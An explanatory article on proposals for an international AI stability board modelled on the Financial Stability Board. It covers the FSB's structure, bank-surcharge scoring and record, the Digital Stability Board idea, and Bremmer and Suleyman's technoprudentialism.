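# Techno-prudential governance of frontier AI: proposals for a stability board of governments and companies

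## Systemic risk and the Financial Stability Board

Techno-prudential governance is the idea that governments should manage the dangers of powerful general-purpose AI much as central banks and regulators manage threats to the whole financial system, by finding risks to global stability early and limiting them without stopping innovation. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed it in 2023 under the name "technoprudentialism". Its main proposal is an AI stability board, a standing international body that would watch for system-wide risks, set standards and coordinate responses. The proposals differ in how they bring governments and AI companies together. No such board exists as of 6 December 2026.

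These plans are modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system and coordinates national regulators. The Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, set it up in 2009 in response to a financial crisis.

### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads, or strikes many parts of a system at once, so that the whole system stops working. Both happened in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. American lenders had made many mortgage loans to people with poor credit, and investment banks had packaged the loans into securities that banks and funds around the world bought, often with borrowed money. When US house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, these securities lost value everywhere at once. Lenders could not easily tell which institutions held the worst of them, so they grew wary of lending to almost anyone.

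On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Reserve Primary, an American fund where investors kept cash much as they would in a bank, held some of Lehman's debt, and a day later its shares were worth less than the dollar investors had paid for them. Investors then pulled their money out of similar funds, including funds with no Lehman debt. Those funds had been buying the short-term debt that ordinary companies use to pay wages and suppliers, so companies began to have trouble borrowing too. In the same week the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold banks in America and Europe protection against losses on mortgage securities. If AIG had collapsed, the banks would have had to bear those losses themselves. World output shrank in 2009.

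Before the crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank, taken alone, had enough capital. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A bank can pass this test while making the financial system less safe.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and its supervisor requires capital of at least 5% of assets. A loss of 1 leaves it with capital of 4 against assets of 99, or about 4%. To get back to 5%, the bank can sell 19 of its assets and repay debt with the proceeds, which leaves capital of 4 against assets of 80. This is sensible for one bank, but if every bank holds similar assets and sells in the same week, prices drop. If they fall by 1%, each bank loses another 0.8, its capital goes down to 3.2, and it has to sell about 15 more. The selling has weakened every bank, even though each one followed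 the rule.

Macroprudential policy is financial regulation that aims to keep the whole system safe, rather than each individual firm. Regulators look at what banks hold in common and how they depend on one another. They can require banks to build up capital in good years, so that the banks can absorb losses in bad years without rushing to sell assets. They can also require more capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Banks object that capital is costly and that such rules make loans more expensive. The usual reply is that other banks, companies and taxpayers bear much of the cost when a very large bank collapses, so its shareholders would choose too little capital if left to decide.

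A single country can do only part of this. Banks lend and borrow across borders, so weak rules in one country can cause a crisis in another, and a government that tightens its rules alone may put its banks at a disadvantage. Finance ministers saw the need for some international coordination well before 2007.

### From the Forum of 1999 to the Board of 2009

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven (G7) founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, following recommendations by Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank (FSB, 2018). One of the Forum's first jobs was to gather existing international standards for sound regulation and choose 12 to promote as worldwide priorities.

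The Forum had trouble getting countries to adopt the standards. *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* says the Forum had a basic legitimacy problem because it left out the countries whose practices it hoped to change. Developing countries had very little representation in many of the bodies that wrote the standards, which weakened their commitment to following them.

The Financial Stability Forum was eight years old when the crisis began. When G20 leaders met in London on 2 April 2009, they replaced it with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which had a broader mandate and included large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. This addressed the Forum's narrow membership, which *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) criticises. According to the preamble to the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), leaders endorsed a first charter in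 Pittsburgh in September 2009 and a revised one in Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012. In January 2013 the FSB became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, with its seat in Basel.

### Members and staff

Three kinds of body can join the FSB. The largest group consists of national authorities responsible for financial stability: finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. The other two are international financial institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and the international committees that write financial standards. One of these committees, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, writes the global rules on bank capital.

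The FSB (2026) lists 24 member countries and jurisdictions, plus the European Union. Its six regional groups include about 70 more. A country's number of seats depends on the size of its economy, its financial market activity and how it divides responsibility for financial stability. The United States has three members (the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission), while Singapore has only its monetary authority.

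All members meet in the Plenary, the only body that can take decisions for the FSB. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, 59 of the Plenary's representatives come from the member jurisdictions, six from the international financial institutions and eight from the standard-setting and central bank bodies. They are central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies, deputy finance ministers, or their immediate deputies. The chair is Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who in 2026 warned G20 finance ministers about the risks of frontier AI models.

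The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, hosts the FSB's secretariat in Basel and provides funding. The secretariat has only 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities, so the FSB relies mainly on expertise in those authorities. An AI stability board built the same way would need governments that already employ people who understand frontier models.

### How the board works

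Suppose central banks notice many banks lending to the same kind of investment fund. An FSB committee on vulnerabilities, led by Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem, assesses the danger and proposes action to the Plenary. The committee also contributes to an early warning exercise that the FSB runs with the IMF. The FSB coordinates with any existing standard-setter that covers the problem, such as the Basel Committee, and can develop a standard itself if none does.

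The Plenary then has to adopt the result by consensus, after which national governments and regulators must turn the standard into law or supervisory practice. Another FSB committee tracks whether they have done so and organises peer reviews, in which members examine one another's regulation. Every member jurisdiction commits to these reviews, and the FSB reports periodically on how well members keep their commitments.

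Nothing in this process is legally binding. No treaty created the FSB, and under Article 23 its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Under its articles of association (FSB, 2013), its policy decisions are not binding either, and members can withdraw from any activity or decision that conflicts with their own legal or policy frameworks. Registration as a Swiss association gave the board legal personality but no authority over finance ministries.

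This arrangement appeals to governments because officials can agree on a standard without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and can revise it when markets change. But one determined member can block a consensus, and a member that agrees to a standard and then does nothing faces only criticism from its peers and perhaps some wariness from foreign investors and regulators. This pressure works best on governments that want their banks to do business abroad. How much it has achieved since 2009 is debatable.

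Private firms are not members of the FSB, and banks, insurers and funds fit none of the membership categories in its charter. The charter does provide for consultation with the private sector and for public consultation on policy proposals, and the FSB told the G20 in 2012 that it should also hold round-tables and hearings with market participants. The chair can invite private representatives to particular sessions of the Plenary after consulting the members, a rule that was also in the original 2009 charter. The member closest to an exception is the International Accounting Standards Board, which is privately run but sets accounting standards and is not a firm under supervision. Several of the proposals for AI would instead give companies a formal place.

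Writers on AI also borrow from two other financial bodies. Unlike the FSB, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is funded by the brokerage industry and enforces binding rules on US brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), like the FSB, consists mainly of governments and is not based on a treaty, but it deals with money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short of its standards.

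### How a bank gets its surcharge

The FSB's most concrete macroprudential product is its annual list of global systemically important banks. These banks must hold extra capital because their failure would endanger the global financial system. The FSB identified the first group in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The latest list came out on 25 November 2026. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reported for Reuters that it has the same 29 banks as in each year since 2023.

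The Basel Committee wrote the scoring method. Large banks send figures to their national supervisors, who check them. For each figure, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in the sample. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lists these totals. At the end of 2024, total exposures were €112,282 billion, so a bank with exposures of €2,000 billion had 1.78% of the total, or 178 basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

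The figures fall into five categories, and the bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores. The Spanish bank Santander is a useful example because Spain's central bank confirmed its result on 2 December 2026. OKDIARIO's *Santander gana peso en la banca mundial* (2026) gives its overall score, 208, and three of its category scores, all from end-of-2025 data.

| Category | What the bank reports | Why it matters if the bank fails | Santander's score |
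|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Larger losses | 178 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Losses in more countries | 493 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities outstanding | Losses spread to other firms | About 203 together with substitutability |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume | Customers may find no replacement for its services | See above |
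| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities for trading or sale | Authorities need longer to wind it up | 166 |

An average of 208 over five categories implies a total of 1,040. The three known scores add up to 837, which leaves roughly 203 for interconnectedness and substitutability together. Santander's foreign business raises its score the most. If its cross-border score were only as high as its size score, the average would be about 145.

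The cut-off score for the list is 130. Above it, each band of 100 points forms a "bucket" with its own surcharge, which the bank must hold in the highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' equity. Supervisors can use their judgement to place a bank in a different bucket. The banks in the table below come from *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a report on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

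| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, MUFG, Santander and Wells Fargo |

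Santander's score of 208 points puts it in bucket 1, 22 points below bucket 2. Its surcharge requires it to hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The requirement applies in 2028 and is based on the bank's balance sheet from two years earlier.

National authorities impose the surcharge because the FSB cannot. Spain's central bank sets it for Santander, and the Federal Reserve sets it for American banks. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026) explains that the Basel rules are a common minimum, and countries can go beyond them. Spain also sets a buffer for banks that matter to its domestic system, and only the higher of this buffer and the global surcharge applies. Santander's domestic buffer for 2027 is 1.25%, higher than its global surcharge.

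BNP Paribas, which moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3 in 2026, is in a similar position. Its global surcharge will rise to 2% in 2028, but Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) puts its domestic buffer for that year at 2% as well. The bank had a core capital ratio of 12.91% in September 2026, so neither buffer looks hard to meet. The move could still affect its leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures regardless of their risk. The required ratio would rise from 3.85% to 4.10%, and BNP Paribas stood at 4.44%.

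Extra capital makes a failure less likely, while other rules for banks on the list aim to limit the damage if one fails. The banks must hold bonds and other instruments that authorities can write down or convert into shares when a bank is close to collapse, so that investors, not taxpayers, take the losses. They must also prepare plans for their own orderly winding-up.

The scoring has a weakness for anyone who wants to copy it, because it measures each bank's share of the sample's activity. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. Total exposures in the sample grew by 69% in euro terms between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, and that growth by itself moved no bank into a higher bucket. The list therefore cannot show whether the system as a whole has become more dangerous, only which banks matter most.

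The substitutability score is also capped at 500 points, so a bank that would otherwise score 1,000 in that category adds 100 points to its average instead of 200. *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score*, a Risk.net article, reports that the cap had kept JPMorgan out of the top bucket for twelve years. Portfolio describes that bucket as deliberately empty, to deter further growth. The cap weakens that deterrent for JPMorgan, because growth in the services where it is hardest to replace no longer adds to its score.

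Banks can also shrink their balance sheets briefly around the reporting date, which supervisors call window dressing. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against it on 16 October and opened a consultation on the scoring method. Supervisors can correct such problems because banks must report their figures to a public authority that checks them. Before an AI stability board could rank AI developers by systemic importance, it would need the same kind of reporting and some agreement on what to count.

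## The Financial Stability Board's record, 2009 to 2026

The surcharge on the largest banks is part of a package of reforms that G20 leaders endorsed at Cannes in November 2011. The reforms were meant to end the problem of banks that are "too big to fail", whose collapse would do so much harm that governments feel forced to rescue them. The FSB developed the package with the Basel Committee and began evaluating the results in 2019. That evaluation is the fullest evidence on whether the FSB works, although people from the FSB's own member institutions carried it out.

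### Rules for the largest banks

When investors expect a government to rescue a bank, they lend to it cheaply and do little to monitor its risks. The bank then has a reason to take too much risk, because taxpayers would bear part of any loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The FSB's remedy is resolution, a procedure in which a public authority takes control of a failing bank, keeps its essential services running and makes shareholders and certain bondholders bear losses. The FSB wrote the international standard for resolution, the Key Attributes, which has 12 parts on matters such as legal powers, funding and cooperation between countries.

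Resolution relies on bonds that the largest banks must issue to absorb losses. These bonds and the banks' capital count towards total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), for which the FSB set a standard in 2015. For example, a bank might fund assets of 100 with 6 of capital, 10 of these bonds and 84 of deposits and other debt. If it loses 8, the shareholders lose their whole 6 and the bondholders lose 2. The authority then turns 6 of the remaining 8 in bonds into new shares. The bank now has assets of 92 and capital of 6, its depositors have lost nothing, and the bondholders own it.

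The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) reports that every member jurisdiction that is home or an important host to a global systemically important bank, except Brazil, has issued a TLAC requirement. The FSB estimates that all the banks subject to the final requirement in 2022 met it.

International banks are harder to wind up than domestic ones. When the FSB counted subsidiaries for its evaluation, the average bank on the list had 1,203 of them in more than 40 jurisdictions. If each country's regulator seizes whatever assets are within reach, the parent company cannot move money to the subsidiary that needs it. Regulators from the countries concerned now meet in a crisis management group for each bank and have signed agreements on how to cooperate. About 80% of the banks have joined an industry protocol that prevents trading partners from immediately cancelling financial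 contracts when resolution begins.

### What the evaluation found

The FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) was a draft for public comment. Claudia Buch, then vice-president of Germany's central bank, led the working group, and six academics commented on its methods.

For the effects on banks' behaviour, the group used a difference-in-differences design. It compared banks before and after 2012, when the reforms began to take effect, and sorted them into global systemically important banks, domestic ones, banks subject to only some of the rules, and a control group. The estimated effect is

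(change in the regulated banks) − (change in the control group).

The subtraction removes anything that affected all banks equally, such as an economic recovery. It cannot remove events that affected mainly large banks.

In 2011 all four groups had average capital of around 12% of their risk-weighted assets. By 2018 the three regulated groups had reached about 16%, well above the control group, but most differences between groups were not statistically significant. Basel III, the global overhaul of bank capital and liquidity rules, and tougher stress tests also pushed banks to raise capital in those years. Measured without risk weights, the largest banks still had the least capital, at about 6% of total assets, compared with more than 7% in every other group.

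The working group also tried to measure moral hazard, in part through the price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a borrower's default. If insuring a very large bank's debt costs less than its own finances justify, investors are probably counting on a rescue. By this measure, the advantage of systemically important banks was significantly smaller in 2012–2019 than in 2009–2011, but not significantly smaller than before the crisis, when investors underestimated the risks of banks in general. Estimates from bond prices varied by region, with a decline for Canada's global banks but no robust decline for German ones.

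There was better evidence that investors take resolution seriously. In most resolution plans, the holding company's bondholders lose money first while its operating subsidiaries stay open. Since 2014, insuring holding companies' debt has become more expensive relative to insuring their subsidiaries' debt. Funding advantages were also smaller in countries that had implemented more of the resolution reforms, although this is a correlation.

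Banks had warned that the rules would reduce lending. The working group found no fall in total credit, because other lenders replaced the business that the largest banks gave up. It estimated the benefits of the reforms at 0.30% of GDP (about $216 billion across the FSB's members) and the costs at 0.09% (about $65 billion). The benefit estimate comes from a model that assumes more capital makes crises less likely, so it is not evidence that more capital does so. The cost estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that banks pass every extra cost on to borrowers and that borrowers never switch to a cheaper lender.

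The FSB (2021) concluded in its final report that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk without material side effects, but that some gaps remained. It acknowledged that the evidence was indirect because authorities had put few banks through resolution.

In *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, the economist Martin Hellwig agreed that the system was "safer, but not safe", but he doubted that authorities could resolve a large bank without serious damage to the rest of the economy. He also thought the evaluation focused too narrowly on capital as protection against bankruptcy and a check on risk-taking. Ample capital also makes forced sales of assets after a loss less likely.

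### Do macroprudential tools restrain credit booms?

Resolution deals with banks that are already failing. Macroprudential policy also tries to prevent the lending booms that come before many crises, for example by limiting how much people can borrow to buy a home. National authorities operate these tools, so studies of them test the theory behind the FSB more than the institution itself.

Araujo, Patnam and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Macroprudential Policy*, an International Monetary Fund paper, combined 6,627 estimates from 58 studies. Each estimate comes from an equation of the form

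y = βM + ζX + u,

where y is an outcome such as credit growth, X stands for other influences, u is the unexplained remainder and β is the effect of the policy. In most of the studies, M is 1 when the authorities tighten a tool, −1 when they loosen it and 0 otherwise, so a small change counts as much as a large one. Tightening had a statistically significant effect on credit. The effects on house prices were weaker and less precise, and loosening did less than tightening.

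In *House price booms and policy choices*, a paper for the European Central Bank, Fell (2026) found the same pattern in 81 studies. He also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which raising capital requirements by one percentage point slows annual credit growth by about 0.7 points, for example from 8% to 7.3%, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. This effect is useful but too small to stop a strong boom unless regulators raise requirements a lot.

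Macroprudential policy can reduce output. Richter, Schularick and Shim studied limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home. Policymakers tend to tighten these limits when credit is already growing fast, so the researchers reweighted the data to imitate random timing and separate cause from effect. Lowering the limit by 10 percentage points, say from 90% to 80%, substantially affected credit and house prices. It also reduced output by 1.1%, about as much as a quarter-point rise in interest rates, though this estimate was imprecise and the effect appeared only in emerging economies. However, *Stylised facts on the effectiveness of macroprudential policy* cites research on advanced economies in which tighter policy made severe downturns less common.

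Araujo and colleagues also found leakages. Studies of individual banks and borrowers found effects up to three times as large as those in studies of whole economies, possibly because foreign banks and non-bank lenders supply some of the credit that regulated banks no longer provide. This is an argument for international coordination, and non-bank finance is the area where the FSB has had the most trouble.

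### March 2020 and the non-banks

Non-bank finance includes investment funds, insurers, pension funds and other firms that hold or lend money without being banks. Its share of global financial assets reached 49.1% in 2023, and the FSB attributes part of the growth since the financial crisis to stricter rules for banks.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to turn their holdings into cash. Money market funds, which had suffered a run after Lehman's collapse, again faced heavy withdrawals, and central banks had to step in. Regulators had responded to the earlier run with international standards for these funds in 2012, and a 2020 review found that nine jurisdictions with about 95% of the funds' assets were generally following them.

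The rules were part of the problem. Some set thresholds, such as a minimum level of easily sold assets below which a fund could charge investors for withdrawing or stop them from doing so. Investors therefore had a reason to withdraw before a fund reached the threshold.

The FSB proposed new measures in 2021. By early 2024 seven jurisdictions, including the United States, China and Japan, had introduced new tools or adjusted old ones, while the European Union and the United Kingdom were still working on theirs. Progress was similar for funds that let investors withdraw quickly but hold bonds that take longer to sell. The FSB issued recommendations in 2017, found that the funds' design had hardly changed, and issued stronger recommendations in December 2023. It plans to assess by the end of 2028 whether the stronger ones work.

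Banks did better in 2020 than in 2008, and the FSB could reasonably claim some credit. But governments and central banks were also supporting the whole economy, and the FSB (2021) acknowledged that this had helped banks absorb the shock.

### The bank failures of 2023

Credit Suisse was on the list of global systemically important banks and had prepared for resolution. When customers withdrew their money in March 2023, the Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS to buy it, with central bank loans and a government guarantee. The FSB's review concluded that the resolution framework was credible, and that loss-absorbing capacity, advance planning and cooperation between countries had limited the damage. These preparations may well have given the authorities more options, but the largest bank failure since 2008 did not test the full resolution procedure.

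In its review, the FSB called for better arrangements for temporary public funding during a resolution and more work to ensure that authorities could impose losses on bondholders in practice. The 2020 evaluation had already listed funding among the obstacles to resolution.

Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on the FSB's list, failed in the same month. The US government protected all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared runs on other banks. A list of the most dangerous firms gives little protection against a panic that starts with a smaller one. The evaluation had noted that governments were still using public money for small and medium-sized banks, even in countries with well-developed resolution rules.

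### Slow and uneven implementation

In 2025 the G20 asked the FSB to examine how well members were carrying out the reforms they had agreed to. Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB and vice chair of the Federal Reserve, leads the work. His interim report of October 2025 describes much progress but also a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years".

Basel III is the most important case of delayed implementation. The Basel Committee agreed its last part in 2017 and set a deadline of January 2023. In October 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom still had not implemented it. The UK planned to do so at the start of 2027. American regulators had published a proposal in 2023, failed to win support for it and announced no new timetable. The European Union had finished its rules on banks' trading activities but postponed them. Quarles and his colleagues expect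 nearly 20 years to pass between the start of Basel III and its full application.

The FSB also knows less about compliance than its many progress reports suggest. It has methods for assessing whether a country meets the Key Attributes for banks and insurers, but nobody had carried out such an assessment by October 2025. For banks, the FSB regularly tracks only five of the 12 parts of the Key Attributes and relies on members' self-reports. It does not regularly track funding, the weakness that Credit Suisse exposed.

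In its annual report, the FSB (2026) confirmed the slowdown and said the next phase of the review would look for the causes. The FSB described progress on resolution as "evident but uneven" (quoted in PostTrade 360, *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*). A peer review of public funding arrangements was due in 2026.

Crypto-assets show the same gap between agreement and action. The FSB published a global framework in July 2023. In a survey six months later, 93% of members had rules for crypto-assets or planned to introduce them, and 62% expected their rules to match the framework by 2025. By October 2025, few had finished their rules for global stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

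These tokens are now worth about $300 billion, according to EFE's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos soberanos* (2026), a report on an October letter from the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20. An issuer does not know who holds its tokens or in which country they will redeem them. If many holders redeemed at once, the issuer would have to sell the US government bonds that back the tokens, which could disrupt ordinary markets. No single national regulator can see the whole risk.

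### Weak law and narrow membership

Critics attribute these delays to the FSB's lack of legal force. A government can accept a standard in Basel and then drop it when banks or legislators object at home. According to the FSB's own review, the system relies on the expectation that members will do what they agreed to.

The other common criticism is about who makes the decisions. Ten of the FSB's 25 member jurisdictions are emerging or developing economies (FSB, 2026). Countries that belong only to its regional groups have no say in the Plenary's decisions. Yet FSB standards affect them, because foreign banks operate in their markets and the IMF and World Bank use many of the same standards to assess countries' financial systems. The change from Forum to Board in 2009 addressed this criticism only for the large emerging economies.

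Defenders of the FSB reply that a stronger body would have been slower and might not exist at all. The FSB published standards for bankers' pay within six months of its creation and had its resolution standard ready by November 2011. Countries such as the United States and China would probably have resisted a treaty that gave an outside body power over their banks. They belong to the FSB because membership commits them to so little.

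The arrangement can also adapt to political strain. Russia is still a member, but its authorities have agreed not to take part until further notice, so the other members did not have to expel it or stop meeting. In a foreword published in March, Bailey wrote that multilateralism was being tested (FSB, 2026).

The reply is convincing about the speed of agreement but weaker on implementation, as Basel III shows. A binding treaty might not have solved that problem either, because governments that will not implement a voluntary standard may refuse to sign a compulsory one.

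### What the successes depended on

The FSB has done best where national regulators already had legal powers. Bank supervisors could impose a new surcharge because they had licensed and inspected banks since long before 2009. Resolution required new laws, and the full set of powers is still found mainly in a few large financial centres such as the EU, the UK and the US. Cooperation on crypto-assets has been uneven, partly because some regulators had no clear responsibility for them.

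Regulators also needed to share data. They can score the largest banks because every bank reports the same figures each year. The FSB has tried since 2015 to collect comparable data on securities financing, which includes short-term loans secured on bonds and shares. These loans let funds build up debt that they may have to repay suddenly when prices fall. Ten years later, one jurisdiction had fully complied, 14 had partially complied and nine had not complied. They cited problems with computer systems and confidentiality laws.

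FSB members have adopted the recommendations from the years just after the financial crisis more fully than the later ones. Quarles and his colleagues think this may be because the crisis was still recent, though the pandemic also drew regulators' attention elsewhere. Switzerland began a major reform of its own rules after Credit Suisse failed.

Finally, regulators had an agreed way to measure risk for banks, but they had less success with other institutions. The FSB published a list of systemically important insurers in 2013, suspended it from 2020 and abandoned it in 2022 in favour of monitoring the insurance sector as a whole. In 2014 and 2015 it consulted on a method for identifying investment funds and other non-banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, but it has not pursued the idea since.

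## First proposals for technology, 2019 to 2023

The first calls to copy the FSB for technology were about social media. In May 2019 the Canadian technology entrepreneur Jim Balsillie addressed the International Grand Committee, a group of legislators from several countries investigating disinformation and the misuse of personal data. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he asked them to found a "digital stability board" modelled on the FSB. He suggested that the committee's nine member countries and the five others attending could all be founding members.

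Balsillie chaired the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and its researchers developed the idea over the next two years.

### The Digital Stability Board

Robert Fay, who had joined CIGI from the Bank of Canada, thought the large platforms resembled the big banks before 2008. In *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, a 2019 article for The Irish Times, Fay wrote that a few companies such as Google and Facebook dominated their field, outsiders could not see how they operated, and regulators supervised them lightly. They operated worldwide, while the few rules that existed were national. Fay also saw systemic risk in the links between connected devices, 5G networks and digital identities.

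In April 2020, as the pandemic moved work, school and shopping online, Rohinton Medhora, CIGI's president, and Taylor Owen published *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods* on Project Syndicate. The essay called for a digital version of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where the Allies planned the postwar financial order. Fay and Medhora (2021) gave the fullest design for the board in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*. They addressed it to the G20, which had created the FSB during a crisis and which they thought could do the same again.

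The proposed board would have a Plenary that met at least once a year, set priorities and reported to the G20. Working groups of officials, regulators, standard-setters, civil society organisations and the platforms would prepare its work. In Fay's earlier version, the Plenary consisted of officials from the member countries, so the platforms could help to draft the rules but officials would decide on them. The member countries would pay for the board, with some help from voluntary donations and from participants who gave their time to the working groups.

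Fay and Medhora gave the board five tasks:

- to coordinate standards and policies on matters such as privacy, disinformation, competition and elections;
- to monitor whether countries carry them out and whether the platforms obey them;
- to look for risks in the digital economy that need an international response;
- to test new rules in "sandboxes", small trials that regulators supervise;
- to pass its results on to other organisations and to countries with few experts of their own.

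Suppose a video platform changes its recommendation algorithm, and false claims about voting then spread in several countries. The board's staff would examine the algorithm and the platform's data. A working group would draft a standard, the Plenary would adopt it, and national regulators would apply it with local variations. Later the board would review whether the platform had complied. The FSB has no equivalent of this last step, because its members review one another's regulation and leave the supervision of individual banks to national authorities.

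The plan was weakest on access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Fay and Medhora expected the platforms to resist, and replied that financial and pharmaceutical regulators already have this kind of access. But those regulators have it because national laws let them license and inspect companies. Without a treaty, the Digital Stability Board would have had to wait for its members to pass similar laws, and they disagreed about what such laws should do. According to Fay and Medhora, the United States let platforms set most of their own terms, the European Union protected personal data and tried to limit market power, and China kept data at home and promoted national champions. Governments also have no shared aim for what people may say online, whereas finance ministers agree that banks should not collapse.

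Perhaps for this reason, Fay and Medhora wanted the board to begin with technical standards in areas such as data security and the explanation of automated decisions. Several organisations were already writing these standards, with little coordination. Laws tend to lag behind technology, and when governments legislate, they often adopt an existing standard. Fay and Medhora did not think the IMF or the World Bank could do this job, because both were busy and neither covered the whole subject.

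The G20 did not set up the board, but the idea kept some supporters. In 2022 a group of 30 academics led by Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, and Bruno Liebhaberg recommended it in *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems*, a report for CERRE, a European think tank on regulation. Their version included industry representatives. In slides for the UN's trade and development body, CIGI proposed starting with a "coalition of the willing" drawn from the Grand Committee and gave developing countries an explicit role.

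Balsillie was still asking governments to create the board in May 2024 (*United Nations AI Summit*, 2024). He advised them not to focus on existential risks, which he called undefinable and unquantifiable. This is a serious objection to a stability board for AI, since the FSB has made most progress where regulators agreed on how to measure a danger. Bremmer and Suleyman, however, wanted their board to prepare for both visible dangers and those that nobody could yet measure.

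### The power of AI companies

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued that AI was moving power from states to the companies that build it. Their essay, *The AI Power Paradox*, appeared in the magazine Foreign Affairs that August. Bremmer runs Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Suleyman was then chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI and had earlier co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind.

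Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that, outside China, a handful of companies decided what AI models could do, who could use them and where. These companies guarded their algorithms and computing power, so they alone understood most of what they were making. Bremmer calls this a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that used to belong to states. Internet platforms already had some of this power, and the EU took a decade or more to regulate them. Bremmer and Suleyman thought AI would leave governments much less time.

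They gave several reasons. The computing power behind the largest models had grown about tenfold every year for a decade. Copying a model was cheap, and Meta's Llama-1 had leaked online within days of its release. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source developers had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth its size. Almost all AI has both civilian and military uses, so a program that diagnoses diseases might also help someone create one. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a short companion paper, describes the paradox that AI is too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban.

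Bremmer and Suleyman's claim about power was largely right about knowledge, since in 2023 no government could build a frontier model or say in detail how one worked. But their own examples show that states had kept a good deal of control. China had tied its technology companies closely to the state, and the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips with considerable success. Companies need chips, data centres, staff and customers, all of which are on some government's territory, and a government can close a data centre without understanding the model inside it. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged that political will was also lacking, which is a different problem from a loss of power.

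They also described two possible futures. The leading companies might keep their advantage, or cheap open-source models might let many smaller developers overtake them. In both cases, they wrote, the AI revolution would happen outside government. But the two futures call for different institutions, because a board could include five companies but not everyone who has downloaded a model.

### Five principles

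Bremmer and Suleyman modelled technoprudentialism on the macroprudential role of the FSB, the Bank for International Settlements and the IMF, and set out five principles for the institutions that would carry it out.

*The AI power paradox*, an essay by Bremmer and Suleyman, argues that AI governance should be precautionary. Because some harms could be irreversible, they want governments to prevent them rather than repair the damage afterwards, and developers to have to show that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold. They do not specify where the threshold should lie or what would count as proof. In a video of the same name, Bremmer applied the principle to regulators as well and warned that careless rules could cut off innovation. A government could cite precaution to delay either a model or a rule, so the essay's placing of the burden of proof on developers matters more than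 its use of the word "precautionary".

Governance should also be agile, meaning institutions should be able to correct their rules as the technology changes. Bremmer contrasted this with NATO and the UN Security Council, which were designed to last and are hard to change.

Bremmer and Suleyman used "inclusive" to mean that companies should take part alongside governments, scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups. They wanted companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI. Companies would not have the same rights as states, which would make some decisions alone and always keep a final veto. Their example of a suitable forum was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of technology companies, research institutions and charities.

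Bremmer and Suleyman's principle that AI governance should be "impermeable" is the hardest to meet. They wanted governance to cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to users, and to be easy to join, with consequences for leaving. They thought one dangerous model from one badly governed place could harm everyone, whereas any country's cuts in greenhouse gas emissions help slow climate change even if some countries do nothing. The FSB is a poor guide here because its membership is limited and its standards are voluntary.

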